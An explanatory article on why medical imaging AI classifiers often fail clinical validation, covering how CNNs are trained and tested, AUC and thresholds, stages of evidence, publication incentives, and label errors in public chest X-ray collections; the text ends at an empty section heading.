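# Why so many medical imaging AI models fail clinical validation

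## How is a medical image classifier built and tested?

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, microscope slides or photographs of the skin and eye. Much of it consists of classifiers, which take an image and return a score for a category such as "pneumonia" or "malignant". Nearly all recent classifiers are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train a network by running it on images with known diagnoses and adjusting the weights slightly each time to make its scores more accurate. Researchers have published thousands of such models, but few have gone through clinical validation, which means gathering evidence that a model does its intended job in the patients and setting where doctors will use it.

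### From pixels to a score

To a computer, an X-ray is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The standard design for turning that grid into a score is the convolutional neural network, or CNN, and its basic part is the filter, a small square of weights, often three by three. The network places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath, adds the products and records the sum. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the sum, until the filter has covered the whole image. For an image I and a filter K with h rows and w columns, the sum at position (i, j) is

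(I ∗ K)(i, j) = Σₘ Σₙ I(i + m, j + n) · K(m, n)

where m runs from 0 to h − 1 and n from 0 to w − 1.

Suppose the three columns of a filter hold −1, 0 and 1. On an even grey patch, the products cancel and the sum is zero. Where the patch is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, the sum is 3. So this filter detects vertical edges that are brighter on the right, as might occur along the border of a bone. The full grid of sums, called the feature map, shows where in the image the pattern occurs.

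*The role of artificial intelligence in the management of liver diseases* describes the steps that follow. An activation function changes the sums in a non-linear way, for instance by setting every negative one to zero. Without it, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. A pooling layer then shrinks each map, for instance by keeping only the largest value in every two-by-two block. Further layers apply new filters to the shrunken maps, so that they respond to combinations of edges, then to textures and larger shapes. Finally, the network joins the last maps into one long list of numbers, and a fully connected layer weights and combines the numbers to produce a score for each category, usually between 0 and 1. Some newer classifiers instead use a vision transformer, which compares patches of the image with one another, but developers label the images and train and test the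 model in the same way.

The filters' weights start out random or copied from a network trained on other pictures, and training adjusts them to reduce the error on the labelled images. Nobody has to design the filters, which is a large part of why a person with no knowledge of radiology can build a classifier quickly. The weakness is that training reinforces any pattern that separates the categories, whether or not it is related to disease.

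CNNs are also prone to overfitting, because a network with enough weights can match peculiarities that occur only in its training images. *Prospects and challenges of deep learning in gynecologic malignancies* lists common remedies, including dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images). Developers can find out whether the remedies worked only by testing the network on images that were not used in training.

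### Where the labels come from, and how developers split the images

Every training and test image needs a label, which many researchers call "ground truth". In the reporting guideline *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) ask researchers to use the term "reference standard" instead, because a medical label may be uncertain.

How uncertain a label is depends on its source. The label may come from a pathologist who examined the tissue under a microscope, or from one or more radiologists who read the images for the study. Radiologists will disagree about some images, so the guideline asks researchers to measure that disagreement. For a large collection, software may extract the diagnosis from the written reports without anyone looking at the images again. The source also affects what an accuracy figure means. An accuracy of 95%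 against biopsy results means the classifier matched the biopsy in 95% of cases, while the same accuracy against a radiologist's readings may include cases where the classifier matched the radiologist's mistakes.

The developer then divides the labelled images into three sets, for example 80/10/10. The developer fits the model's weights on the training set and uses the tuning set to compare versions of the model, choose settings and decide when to stop training. The test set should stay untouched until the model is final, because repeatedly adjusting the model in response to test scores turns the test set into a second tuning set. The split should also be by patient rather than by image. If one patient's scans land in both the training and test sets, the test no longer measures performance on new patients.

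Machine learning researchers usually call the tuning set the "validation set", which has caused a lot of confusion. A physician who reads "validation accuracy 96%" may take it as proof that the model works in practice, when the figure comes from images used to tune the model. Tejani and colleagues discourage the word "validation" and prefer "internal testing" and "external testing". Most papers still use "external validation" for a test on images from a place that supplied no training images.

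### From a score to a decision

A score becomes a decision only when somebody picks a threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive. Take ten invented patients, five with a disease (D) and five healthy (H), in order of the score a classifier gave them:

| Score | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | D | D | D | H | D | H | H | D | H | H |

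With the threshold at 0.55, the classifier flags five people, four of whom have the disease. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged, is also 4 out of 5. Raising the threshold to 0.75 increases specificity to 100% but reduces sensitivity to 60%. Lowering it to 0.30 catches all five diseased patients but also flags three healthy ones, which reduces specificity to 40%.

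One common rule picks the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Here thresholds of 0.55 and 0.75 both give 0.6, so the rule doesn't settle which to use. A doctor would hardly consider them equivalent, because 0.55 misses one patient and raises one false alarm, while 0.75 misses two patients and raises none. Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022) point out in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* that the right choice depends on the consequences of each kind of error and on how common the disease is among the people tested.

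The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a classifier's performance at every threshold, so the choice of one can wait. It plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) on the horizontal axis. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nobody is classified as positive, to the top right, where it is so low that everybody is. A good classifier's curve bulges towards the top left. The area under the curve is called the AUC.

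The area under the curve (AUC) is also the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Pairing each diseased patient in the table with each healthy one gives 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The top three diseased patients outscore all five healthy ones, which accounts for 15 pairs. The diseased patient at 0.60 outscores four healthy patients, and the one at 0.35 outscores two. The diseased patient therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.84. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every diseased patient outscores every healthy one.

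The AUC is also an average of sensitivities. As the threshold falls past each of the five healthy patients in turn, the sensitivity is 60, 80, 80, 100 and 100%, which averages 84%. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives both interpretations.

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) introduced radiologists to the pair-counting account of AUC. In its example, one human reader rated CT images from 109 neurological patients on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Pairing each of the 51 diseased patients with each of the 58 others gave 2,958 pairs. A pair scored 1 if the reader rated the diseased patient as more abnormal, ½ if the ratings tied, and 0 if the order was wrong. The scores totaled 2,642, and dividing by the number of pairs gave an AUC of 0.893.

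Hanley and McNeil also worked out how much an AUC can vary by chance from sample to sample. For the 109 patients the standard error was 0.032, so the true value plausibly lies between about 0.83 and 0.96. For the ten invented patients, whose AUC was 0.84, the same formula gives a standard error of 0.13, so the true value could plausibly be anything from slightly better than chance to perfect. High AUCs from small studies can therefore be very imprecise. Even a precise AUC measures only how well a model orders pairs of patients, and Parodi and colleagues note that patients do not come to the doctor in pairs.

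### The stages of evidence

Testing normally begins with an internal test on held-out images from the same source as the training images. This shows whether what the model learned carries over to new patients from that source. For a long time, most studies were retrospective, meaning they used images that hospitals already had. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 deep-learning papers from 2015 to 2019, classed 98% of them as retrospective. The median study had 460 patients, and the median AUC was 0.903.

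External validation tests the finished model on images from elsewhere, to see whether it still performs well with different scanners, patients and labelling practices. Some reviews also count temporal validation, which uses later patients at the original hospital. That is an easier test because the equipment and staff will be mostly the same.

Whoever selected a set of stored images, whatever their source, may have left out the blurred or doubtful ones. A prospective study enrols patients as they arrive, under a plan fixed beforehand, and so shows how well the model handles ordinary cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) enrolled 1,357 consecutive surgical patients at one centre between October 2024 and November 2025. The researchers generated every prediction before the final pathological diagnosis was available and did not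 retrain or adjust the model during the study. This design is much less likely to overstate performance than a test on stored images, but results from one centre don't establish how the model would perform at others.

Prospective studies are often silent, meaning that the software scores each patient but the doctors never see the score. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists checks for a silent phase that apply equally well to imaging, although the paper is about heart-rhythm drugs. The checks are whether the necessary data arrive, whether the predictions come in time, whether the predicted risks agree with what happens to the patients (calibration), and how often patients fall outside the group the model was meant for.

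A silent study cannot show whether anyone is better off, because nobody acts on the scores. The usual way to test clinical utility, meaning whether using the model improves decisions, outcomes or costs, is a randomised trial. Chance decides who gets care with the AI and who gets care without it, so a difference between the groups beyond what luck would produce can be attributed to the AI. Good accuracy is not enough to establish clinical utility. *TRIAGE* lists several harms that an accurate tool can cause, including alert fatigue, when staff stop reacting because there are too many alarms, and automation bias, the tendency to accept the machine's answer over one's own judgement.

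Monitoring is the last stage and has no fixed end, because hospitals replace scanners, patient populations change and developers release new versions. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, researchers first ran functional and calibration tests on two retrospective datasets. They then monitored the software on two prospective datasets for technical faults and clinical errors, and collected radiologists' comments while the developer updated the model.

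The testing stages vary between sources. *Deep Learning Approaches for Automated Prediction of Treatment Response* summarises a study for the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology that sets out four phases, including a simulation stage with clinicians between the controlled test and the clinic. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, the MIT Critical Data research group gave minimum sizes of 500 patients for prospective studies around the time a device is cleared for sale and 2,000 for later trials of patient outcomes. A tool that outlines a tumour for a surgeon needs different evidence from one that predicts survival, and *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* cautions against reading the stages as one sequence for every application.

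### What it means to fail

When people write that most medical imaging models fail clinical validation, they may mean that nobody tested the models outside the setting where they were built, that the models did worse in new settings, or that the models stayed accurate without helping anyone.

Many published models have not been tested externally. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) covers 705 studies of large pre-trained networks adapted to particular imaging tasks, and 173 of them, about a quarter, had confirmed independent external validation. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) covers 1,063 studies of prediction models, including models that don't use images. Of these studies, 63.9% stopped at model development, 31.2% reached external or temporal validation, and 1.4% reported a prospective evaluation.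 Most of the models in these papers have not failed external validation because they have not undergone it, and some might well pass.

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of classifiers that recognise which standard view of the fetus an ultrasound image shows. In 27 of them, researchers tested the classifier at a centre that had supplied no training data. Accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points, and by between 3.1 and 11.8 points in the middle half of these studies. Whether that amounts to failure depends on the starting accuracy and what the classifier is used for. A classifier that falls from 95% to 89% may still be useful, but one that falls from 80% to 68% probably is not.

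A model can also keep its accuracy and change nothing, perhaps because radiologists already find what it finds, or because an earlier diagnosis does not alter the treatment. Only a study of the model's effects can reveal this, and such studies are scarce. None of the 1,063 neurosurgical papers reported one. An analysis by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, covered by HealthDay (2026), found that three of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

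Han, Acosta and colleagues found in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* that 70 of 86 trials met their primary endpoint. That endpoint was usually diagnostic yield or performance, such as how many lesions doctors found, so a trial could succeed without showing that patients lived longer or felt better.

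## Why are so many classifiers built and published?

A researcher can build a classifier from downloaded files in a few hours on a single computer, and there is a good chance that a journal or conference will publish the result. Testing it on patients requires a hospital's cooperation, ethical approval and months or years of work.

### The usual recipe

In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released more than 100,000 chest X-rays, with labels for up to 14 findings that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Rajpurkar and colleagues used the collection that year to train CheXNet, a 121-layer CNN. According to *Pneumonia Detection on Chest X-Rays Derived from a U-Net Segmentation Model* (2026), they compared it with four radiologists on 420 test images. They used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who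 have the disease) and runs from 0 to 1. CheXNet scored 0.435 for pneumonia and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Both scores are low because pneumonia is ambiguous on an X-ray, but Rajpurkar's team put "Radiologist-Level" in their paper's title, and others set out to repeat the work.

Anyone can now retrain CheXNet with the public code in Zech's *reproduce-chexnet* (2018). The user downloads about 40 GB of images and runs one script. Training needs a graphics card, but people without one can rent one online. Zech's retrained network came within 0.03 of CheXNet's published AUC on each of the 14 findings.

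Strick, Garcia and Huang (2025), in *Reproducing and Improving CheXNet*, followed much the same steps. They started with DenseNet-121, the network design behind CheXNet, and weights already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. The network and its weights are free to download. The ImageNet version ends in a layer with 1,000 outputs, one per category, which don't apply to X-rays. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes the standard fix, in which the developer replaces that layer with one that has an output for each finding, then passes each output through a function that turns it into a score between 0 and 1.

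Strick and colleagues then shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, flipped some of them left to right for variety, trained the network and calculated the AUC for each finding on their test images. The average was 0.79, compared with 0.84 for the original CheXNet. They tried a different error measure, a different training algorithm and random changes to the images' brightness and colour, and reached an average of 0.85. They then put the model on a public web page, where anybody can upload a chest X-ray and receive a list of likely findings.

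They also reported F1 scores, which many authors leave out. For hernia, their first model had an AUC of 0.925 but an F1 score of zero, meaning that it had not correctly flagged any hernias. Its F1 score was also zero for seven other findings. The researchers had used a threshold of 0.5 for every finding, which they concluded was probably too high. A model can rank hernias above nearly everything else and still score them all below 0.5. For the improved model they chose a separate threshold for each finding, which helps explain why the average F1 score rose from 0.08 to 0.39.

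Training a classifier takes little time. Bressem, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Different Deep Learning Architectures for Classification of Chest Radiographs*, trained 14 network designs on CheXpert, another public collection of chest X-rays. Their 210 training runs took 340 hours on a workstation with two graphics cards, and individual runs took between 20 minutes and 5 hours 11 minutes. In *A Systematic Search over Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2020), DenseNet-121 took five to seven hours to train on one gaming graphics card.

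### Why a few hundred images can be enough

Transfer learning is the reuse of a network trained on one task as the starting point for another. It works because the early layers of an image network learn features common to most pictures, such as edges, corners and textures. A network that has learned to find edges in photographs of dogs and lorries doesn't have to relearn how to find them in X-rays of ribs.

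A developer who reuses a trained network can freeze its weights, so that training cannot change them, and fit only a new last layer. In DenseNet-121, the roughly seven million weights below the last layer reduce each image to 1,024 numbers, which the last layer turns into scores. A new last layer for 14 findings needs 14 × 1,024 weights plus 14 constants, or 14,350 values, and one for a single finding needs 1,025. A few hundred images can give a usable estimate of about a thousand values, particularly with the remedies for overfitting, but they could never determine seven million weights from a random start.

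Many developers freeze the early layers and train only the final ones. *Performance Evaluation of Transfer Learning Based Medical Image Classification Techniques* (2025) did this on Google Colab, a service that provides graphics cards through a web browser. Others go on to adjust the whole network. Bressem and colleagues trained the last layer alone for five passes through the images, then the whole network for three more. They made the adjustment steps roughly ten thousand times smaller in those last three passes so that training would refine the borrowed filters without erasing them.

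Developers can also transfer a model twice, first from photographs to a large X-ray collection and then to a small one. Idiap's *Models training runtime and memory footprint*, the documentation for the research institute's software, lists 12 hours for training a DenseNet on the NIH X-rays and half an hour for then adapting it to a small tuberculosis collection.

The method has drawbacks because ImageNet pictures are in colour and usually show one large object, while an X-ray is grey and the diagnosis may depend on a small detail. Shrinking a 2,048-pixel X-ray to 224 pixels merges about 80 pixels into one, and Bressem and colleagues warn that this can erase a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall).

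The choice of network also made little difference in their comparison. Across five findings, the 152-layer network reached a pooled AUC of 0.882 and a 34-layer one reached 0.872. AlexNet, an eight-layer design from 2012, reached 0.839 after 20 minutes of training. With results this close, a researcher who wants to publish a better classifier is usually trying to improve the second or third decimal place of the AUC.

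### How many papers there are

Counts of papers on AI in medicine as a whole depend heavily on the database, the search terms and what each source includes. *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine* gives 435 articles in Web of Science for 2017 and 9,218 for 2022. A PubMed search in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* found 28,180 articles on AI or machine learning for 2024 alone. A language model classed 1,693 of those as mature research, and imaging was the largest specialty among them, with 407. Stanford HAI, which publishes the yearly AI Index, counted 5,477 medical AI publications in 2025.

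These counts still show the number rising, as do counts for narrower fields. Papers on deep learning in tumour radiomics, which extracts measurements of tumours from scans, rose from 253 in 2019 to 1,021 in 2024, according to *Application and integration of deep learning in tumour radiomics*. *Bibliometric Analysis of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Radiology and Medical Imaging* gives 151 papers for 2020 and 559 for 2025.

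AI tools have made the work even easier. Many public copies of the code for the recipe exist, so a coding assistant can write it from a short description, run it and fix the errors, and a chatbot can then draft the paper. It is hard to say how many additional imaging papers this has produced. The steep rise in the Web of Science count came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The rise in paediatric imaging papers from 348 in 2024 to 559 in 2025 might be partly due to AI tools, but that count had also nearly doubled between 2020 and 2022 without them.

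### What researchers gain by building another one

Hospital images are expensive to prepare because someone has to get permission to use them, remove the patients' names and pay specialists to label them. Sourget, Akkoç and colleagues (2024), in *[Citation needed] Data usage and citation practices in medical imaging conferences*, note that researchers often use public collections instead because creating a new one takes so much effort. They searched 4,835 papers from two conferences for 20 public collections and found that a few accounted for much of the use. CheXpert became very popular, while PadChest, another chest X-ray collection released at about the same time, hardly appeared. Their software had only the abstract for nearly half the papers and so missed some uses, but that wouldn't explain a gap between two similar collections.

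The availability of data and competitions also influences which diseases researchers study. In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) compared the shares of papers on lung cancer and on breast cancer. In medical oncology generally, both shares stayed about the same over the years. In the AI literature, the lung cancer share jumped after 2016, although patients' needs had presumably not changed. Varoquaux and Cheplygina suspect the jump came from lung cancer contests that Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, ran around that time.

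The contests rank entrants on leaderboards by their score on a shared test set. More than 1,400 teams took part in the Radiological Society of North America's pneumonia contest in 2018. Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined eight Kaggle contests in medical imaging to see whether the winners were meaningfully better than other strong entries. Each contest had a public test set, which teams could check their scores against as they worked, and a private one for the final ranking. They estimated the noise by measuring how much a typical entry's score changed between the two sets, then compared it with the winner's lead over the entry at the top-10% mark.

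In five of the eight contests, the noise was larger than the winner's lead over the entry at the 10% mark. In a sixth, on outlining pneumothorax, entries did worse on the private set than on the public one by more than that lead, a sign that teams had tuned their models to the public set. The winner clearly improved on the entry at the 10% mark in only the other two.

Career pressure also encourages researchers to build and publish classifiers. Universities judge researchers largely by their publications, and reviewers of methods papers want something new. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a comparison of 179 classifiers on 121 datasets that found no statistically significant difference among the best methods. Researchers who need novelty may therefore add complexity that doesn't improve predictions. Those who find no improvement mostly don't publish, so the published improvements include many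 flukes.

Researchers get less credit for checking someone else's model than for building one. AJMC's *Lung Cancer Risk Models Are Multiplying Faster Than They Can Be Validated* (2026) covers a review that found 91 new models published between January 2020 and January 2026. An earlier review had found 75 from the previous 35 years. Of the new models, 35 assess nodules on CT scans and 56 help decide who should have a scan. Fewer than half had undergone robust external validation, and the reviewers argued for validating or updating the tools already in use before building more.

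### Larger Alzheimer's datasets

One reply is that the field is young and larger datasets will solve these problems. Alzheimer's disease is a good test, because researchers have spent years assembling large collections of brain scans for it. Varoquaux and Cheplygina pooled 478 studies from six systematic reviews. The typical study included more people over the years, and the largest collections grew to more than a thousand.

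Diagnostic accuracy did not rise with the number of published classifiers. Larger studies tended to report lower accuracy than small ones. This was clearest for the question that matters most to doctors: whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment, a slight loss of memory or reasoning, will get worse or stay stable.

Chance and selective publication could produce this pattern without any classifier getting worse. If a classifier's true accuracy is 75%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 6 percentage points on 50 patients and 1.4 points on 1,000. Results from small studies will therefore vary widely, and if researchers mostly publish the good ones, the published small studies will overstate accuracy. Large collections also tend to include more varied patients and scanners, which makes the task harder and closer to real practice. The lower figures are therefore probably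 more realistic.

Still, later large studies did better than earlier ones, so methods have improved on realistic data, but more slowly than the small studies suggested. The improvement did not always come from the newest type of method. One of the reviews found that CNNs were no better at diagnosing Alzheimer's from brain scans than support vector machines, an older and simpler technique.

### How often is the new method really better?

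*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined whether researchers who announce a better method have good evidence for it. The study covered the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing, which accepted 730 of more than 2,300 submissions. It included all 347 accepted papers that were mainly about classification (126) or segmentation (221), which means outlining an organ or lesion. Two researchers independently extracted the details of each paper.

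In more than 80% of the papers, the authors claimed to have beaten earlier methods. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported the claim with a test of statistical significance. Among the classification papers with a separate test set, the median size of that set was 500 images. The median lead over the second-best method was 0.01 in accuracy, or five images out of 500.

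The researchers then estimated the probability that each claim was false, meaning that the second-best method was really as good as the winner or better. Images that both classifiers get right, or both get wrong, cannot show which is better, so the answer depends on the images that only one of them gets right. Call the true share of images that only the new classifier gets right p₁, and the share that only the old one gets right p₂. The claim is false if p₁ is no larger than p₂. On a test of n images, where both classifiers are right on a share c, the observed counts are

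x₁ = n × (accuracy of the new classifier − c)
x₂ = n × (accuracy of the old classifier − c)

The method is Bayesian. It starts with no preference between the two classifiers and uses the counts to work out which values of p₁ and p₂ are plausible. A computer then draws many plausible pairs and counts how often p₁ is no larger than p₂.

Suppose a new classifier gets 75% of 500 images right, an old one gets 74%, and both are right on 67%. Then only the new one is right on 40 images, and only the old one is right on 35. For the new one to be right on 40 of these 75 images is like getting 40 heads in 75 coin tosses, which is no reason to think the coin is biased. The method gives a 28% probability that the old classifier is at least as good. This probability can't exceed 50%, because the new classifier scored higher.

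Published papers typically don't report c, so Christodoulou and colleagues assumed a value. They ran five network designs on 12 other imaging tasks, from eye photographs to colonoscopy, and measured how often two designs both classified the same image correctly. They used the median, 67%, for every paper unless its accuracy figures made that value impossible, in which case they used the nearest possible value.

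Only 43 of the classification papers included all the other numbers the calculation needs. In 86% of those, the probability of a false claim was above 5%, the conventional limit in statistics, and in 58% it was above 30%. The 131 eligible segmentation papers did better, with 53% above the 5% limit, even though their median test set had only 62 images. A segmentation is scored on every pixel, so each image gives far more information than the single right or wrong answer it gives in classification.

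For any single paper, the probability of a false claim depends a lot on the assumed agreement between classifiers. If the two classifiers in the example were both right on 73% of images, the new one alone would be right 10 times and the old one alone 5 times, and the probability would drop to about 11%. If they were both right on only 50%, it would rise to about 37%. The researchers repeated the analysis with agreement of 47% and 83%, the quartiles from their 12 tasks, and reached the same overall conclusion.

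The 86% is the share of 43 papers from one conference in which the evidence falls short of the usual standard. Many of those new methods may really be slightly better. However, the calculation accounts only for chance in which images ended up in the test set. If authors tried several versions on the test images and reported the best, the real risk of a false claim is higher than the estimate.

According to the researchers' simulations, a test set must be at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images, to show a gain of 0.01 in accuracy. In the example above, a test set that large would reduce the probability of a false claim to roughly 5%.

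Researchers still publish very small gains. *C2A* (2026) introduces an add-on for chest X-ray networks. On CheXpert's official validation set, it beat the best of four rivals on each of five findings, by 0.0015 to 0.0064 in AUC. The smallest gain was for consolidation, which is lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter. Bressem and colleagues counted 202 usable frontal images in that set, about 32 of which showed consolidation. That makes about 5,400 pairs of one image with the finding and one without, so a gain of 0.0015 means ranking about eight more pairs correctly. *C2A* reports that its results are statistically significant, but a doctor would be very unlikely to notice the difference.

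### What easy models are good for

Models that take little computing to train are useful for teaching. A student who works through the CheXNet recipe learns how to split data by patient, handle rare findings and set thresholds, all on real images. Zech wrote that releasing the code was meant to make radiology models more transparent and easier to replicate, and encouraged people to use it for their own projects. Graphics cards are also becoming optional. *Towards Democratising Low-Data Medical Image Classification* (2026) trained small networks on an ordinary processor in a median of 69 minutes for a set of skin images and 30 minutes for a set of chest X-rays.

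Classifiers are also useful for comparing methods. Because each training run was short, Bressem and colleagues could train every network five times at each setting and average the results to reduce the effect of chance. They found that small networks do nearly as well as large ones, which can save other people time and money. Repeating a well-known result is worthwhile too. Strick and colleagues confirmed that the CheXNet method gives reasonable AUCs on public data, and pointed out that nobody outside the original team can repeat the comparison with radiologists, because the expert labels for the 420 images used in it were never released.

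A quick test on stored images is a sensible first step, since most ideas will fail and it is better to find that out at little expense. Varoquaux and Cheplygina argue that researchers should run a clinical trial only after thorough evaluation on historical data, because a trial changes how patients are treated.

The harm comes when somebody presents a first attempt as ready for the clinic. Strick and colleagues write that their web page could help radiologists and patients, but they also report that the model often gives moderate probabilities to diseases that aren't there. Its F1 score for pneumonia was 0.08, so, judged by the NIH labels, either it caught at most about 8% of the pneumonia cases or at most about 8% of its pneumonia alarms were right. A worried patient who uploads an X-ray will see a probability for each disease and a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the model,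 but not how often the model is wrong.

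## What is wrong with the public image collections?

CheXNet and its many imitators learned from labels that software extracted from radiologists' written reports. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) built the image collection, described in *ChestX-ray8*, from the archive of the NIH Clinical Center, a research hospital in Maryland. The first release had 108,948 frontal chest X-rays of 32,717 patients, taken between 1992 and 2015, with labels for eight findings. Later that year the NIH team expanded it to 112,120 images and 14 findings, and it became known as ChestX-ray14. A radiologist drew boxes around the disease on 983 of the images, and the team relied on the reports for the rest.

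Two programs searched each report for disease names, and the team kept every mention that either program found. This search also picks up phrases like "no pneumothorax", so the team wrote rules to discard any mention that the radiologist had negated or hedged. The rules use the grammar of the sentence because a simple search for "clear of" may rule out only the first disease in "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion". The team then labeled each image with any of the eight findings that remained, and counted it as normal if its report named no disease at all.

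Wang and colleagues had no expert labels for their own reports, so they tested the software on 2,435 reports from Indiana whose findings people had already listed. Overall, 90% of the software's labels were right, and it found 91% of the listed findings. For pneumonia, only 66% of its labels were right. The test measured how well the software extracted what radiologists wrote, which may differ from what the images show.

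### What a radiologist saw in the images

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 random images for each ChestX-ray14 label and judged under two rules whether the finding was there. The permissive rule accepted any image that could plausibly show the finding. The clinical rule was closer to what a radiologist would report. For each label, the table gives the share of images that really had the finding.

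| Label | Wang and colleagues, against reports | Oakden-Rayner, permissive rule | Oakden-Rayner, clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Nodule | 96% | 76% | 64% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | not checked | 46% | 26% |
| Emphysema | not checked | 14% | 10% |

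Even under the permissive rule, the labels did worse against the images than against the reports for every finding Wang and colleagues had checked except pneumothorax. With 50 images, a figure of 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the gap for pneumonia could be due to chance, but the gap for cardiomegaly is much too large.

Emphysema usually means damaged air sacs in the lungs, but subcutaneous emphysema is air trapped under the skin. The software did not distinguish the two, and 86% of the images labelled "emphysema" showed air under the skin.

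The pneumothorax labels look accurate, but 80% of the images with that label showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. In many of these images, the lung had already re-expanded. Among the images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were right, though that figure probably comes from about ten images. Doctors need help with untreated cases, and the collection has few of them.

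Better software would not solve all of this, because radiologists don't write reports as complete lists of what an image shows. They may write only "no change compared to previous", or leave out a finding that doesn't matter to the doctor who ordered the X-ray. Varoquaux and Cheplygina point out that a follow-up report omitting a known finding can produce a false negative label. Oakden-Rayner checked only images that already had the label in question, so could not measure how common false negatives were, but came across many hernias that the software had missed.

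Oakden-Rayner made these judgements alone, from poor images. The NIH team had reduced at least about 3,000 shades of grey to 255, so the heart often appeared pure white and hid anything behind it. The radiologists who wrote the reports had better images and may also have known other facts, such as that a patient had a fever, so the reports may be right in some of the disagreements. Still, a classifier trained on the reduced images can't learn a sign that isn't visible in them.

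ChestX-ray14 is also less varied than its size suggests. About 7% of the patients had more than ten X-rays each, and those patients account for 45% of the images. Many of these patients were probably in intensive care, where staff may take an X-ray every day and each differs little from the last.

A model can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. On the test images that radiologists relabelled for the CheXNet study, the original NIH labels had an F1 score of 0.288 for pneumonia, well below CheXNet's score, although CheXNet was trained on NIH labels. Training can average out random labelling mistakes, because no visual pattern goes with them, but not consistent ones, such as labelling air under the skin as the lung disease emphysema. A network trained on those labels will learn to find air under the skin, and a test that uses labels from the same software will score this as correct.

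### What later collections improved

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) released 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients, taken at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017. Its labels also came from radiology reports, but they included "uncertain" for phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax", which a cruder rule would mark as negative.

Developers still have to decide what to do with the uncertain cases. The software marked 4,576 examinations as positive for pneumonia and 15,658 as uncertain, so treating "uncertain" as positive gives more than four times as many pneumonia cases as treating it as negative. Irvin and colleagues trained networks both ways. Treating "uncertain" as positive raised the AUC for atelectasis from 0.811 to 0.858 but lowered it for consolidation from 0.932 to 0.899. They tested on only 200 examinations, and the margins of error overlap, so neither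 choice is clearly better.

The more important improvement was that radiologists labelled the test images by looking at the X-rays. Three labelled 200 examinations, and a panel of five labelled another 500. A model that has learned the labelling software's mistakes will score lower on these images.

Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, prepared 377,110 X-rays of emergency patients taken at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. They ran two labelling programs, one of them CheXpert's, and marked the cases where they disagreed. They also assigned patients to standard training, tuning and test sets so that teams can compare results.

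A radiologist read 687 of the Boston reports to check the labelling software. CheXpert's program had an F1 score of 0.992 for finding mentions of pneumonia at Stanford and 0.956 in Boston. Its score for recognising that a radiologist was unsure about pneumonia was 0.817 at Stanford and 0.473 in Boston. The two teams chose their reports differently, which may explain part of the drop, but it seems that labelling software can also do worse on reports from a new hospital.

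Other collections have avoided report-reading software. The organisers of the 2018 pneumonia contest took images from ChestX-ray14 and had radiologists label them. For MURA, a Stanford collection of 40,561 X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders, radiologists marked each examination as normal or abnormal when they first read it. Oakden-Rayner relabelled 714 of the examinations and found that 92% of those with fractures were labelled abnormal in MURA, but only 60% of those with worn joints. Nobody had defined "abnormal", and some of the Stanford radiologists apparently took "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. A model trained on MURA would therefore detect arthritis poorly, and a developer could not have guessed this from the paper that introduced the collection.

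### Skin and brain images

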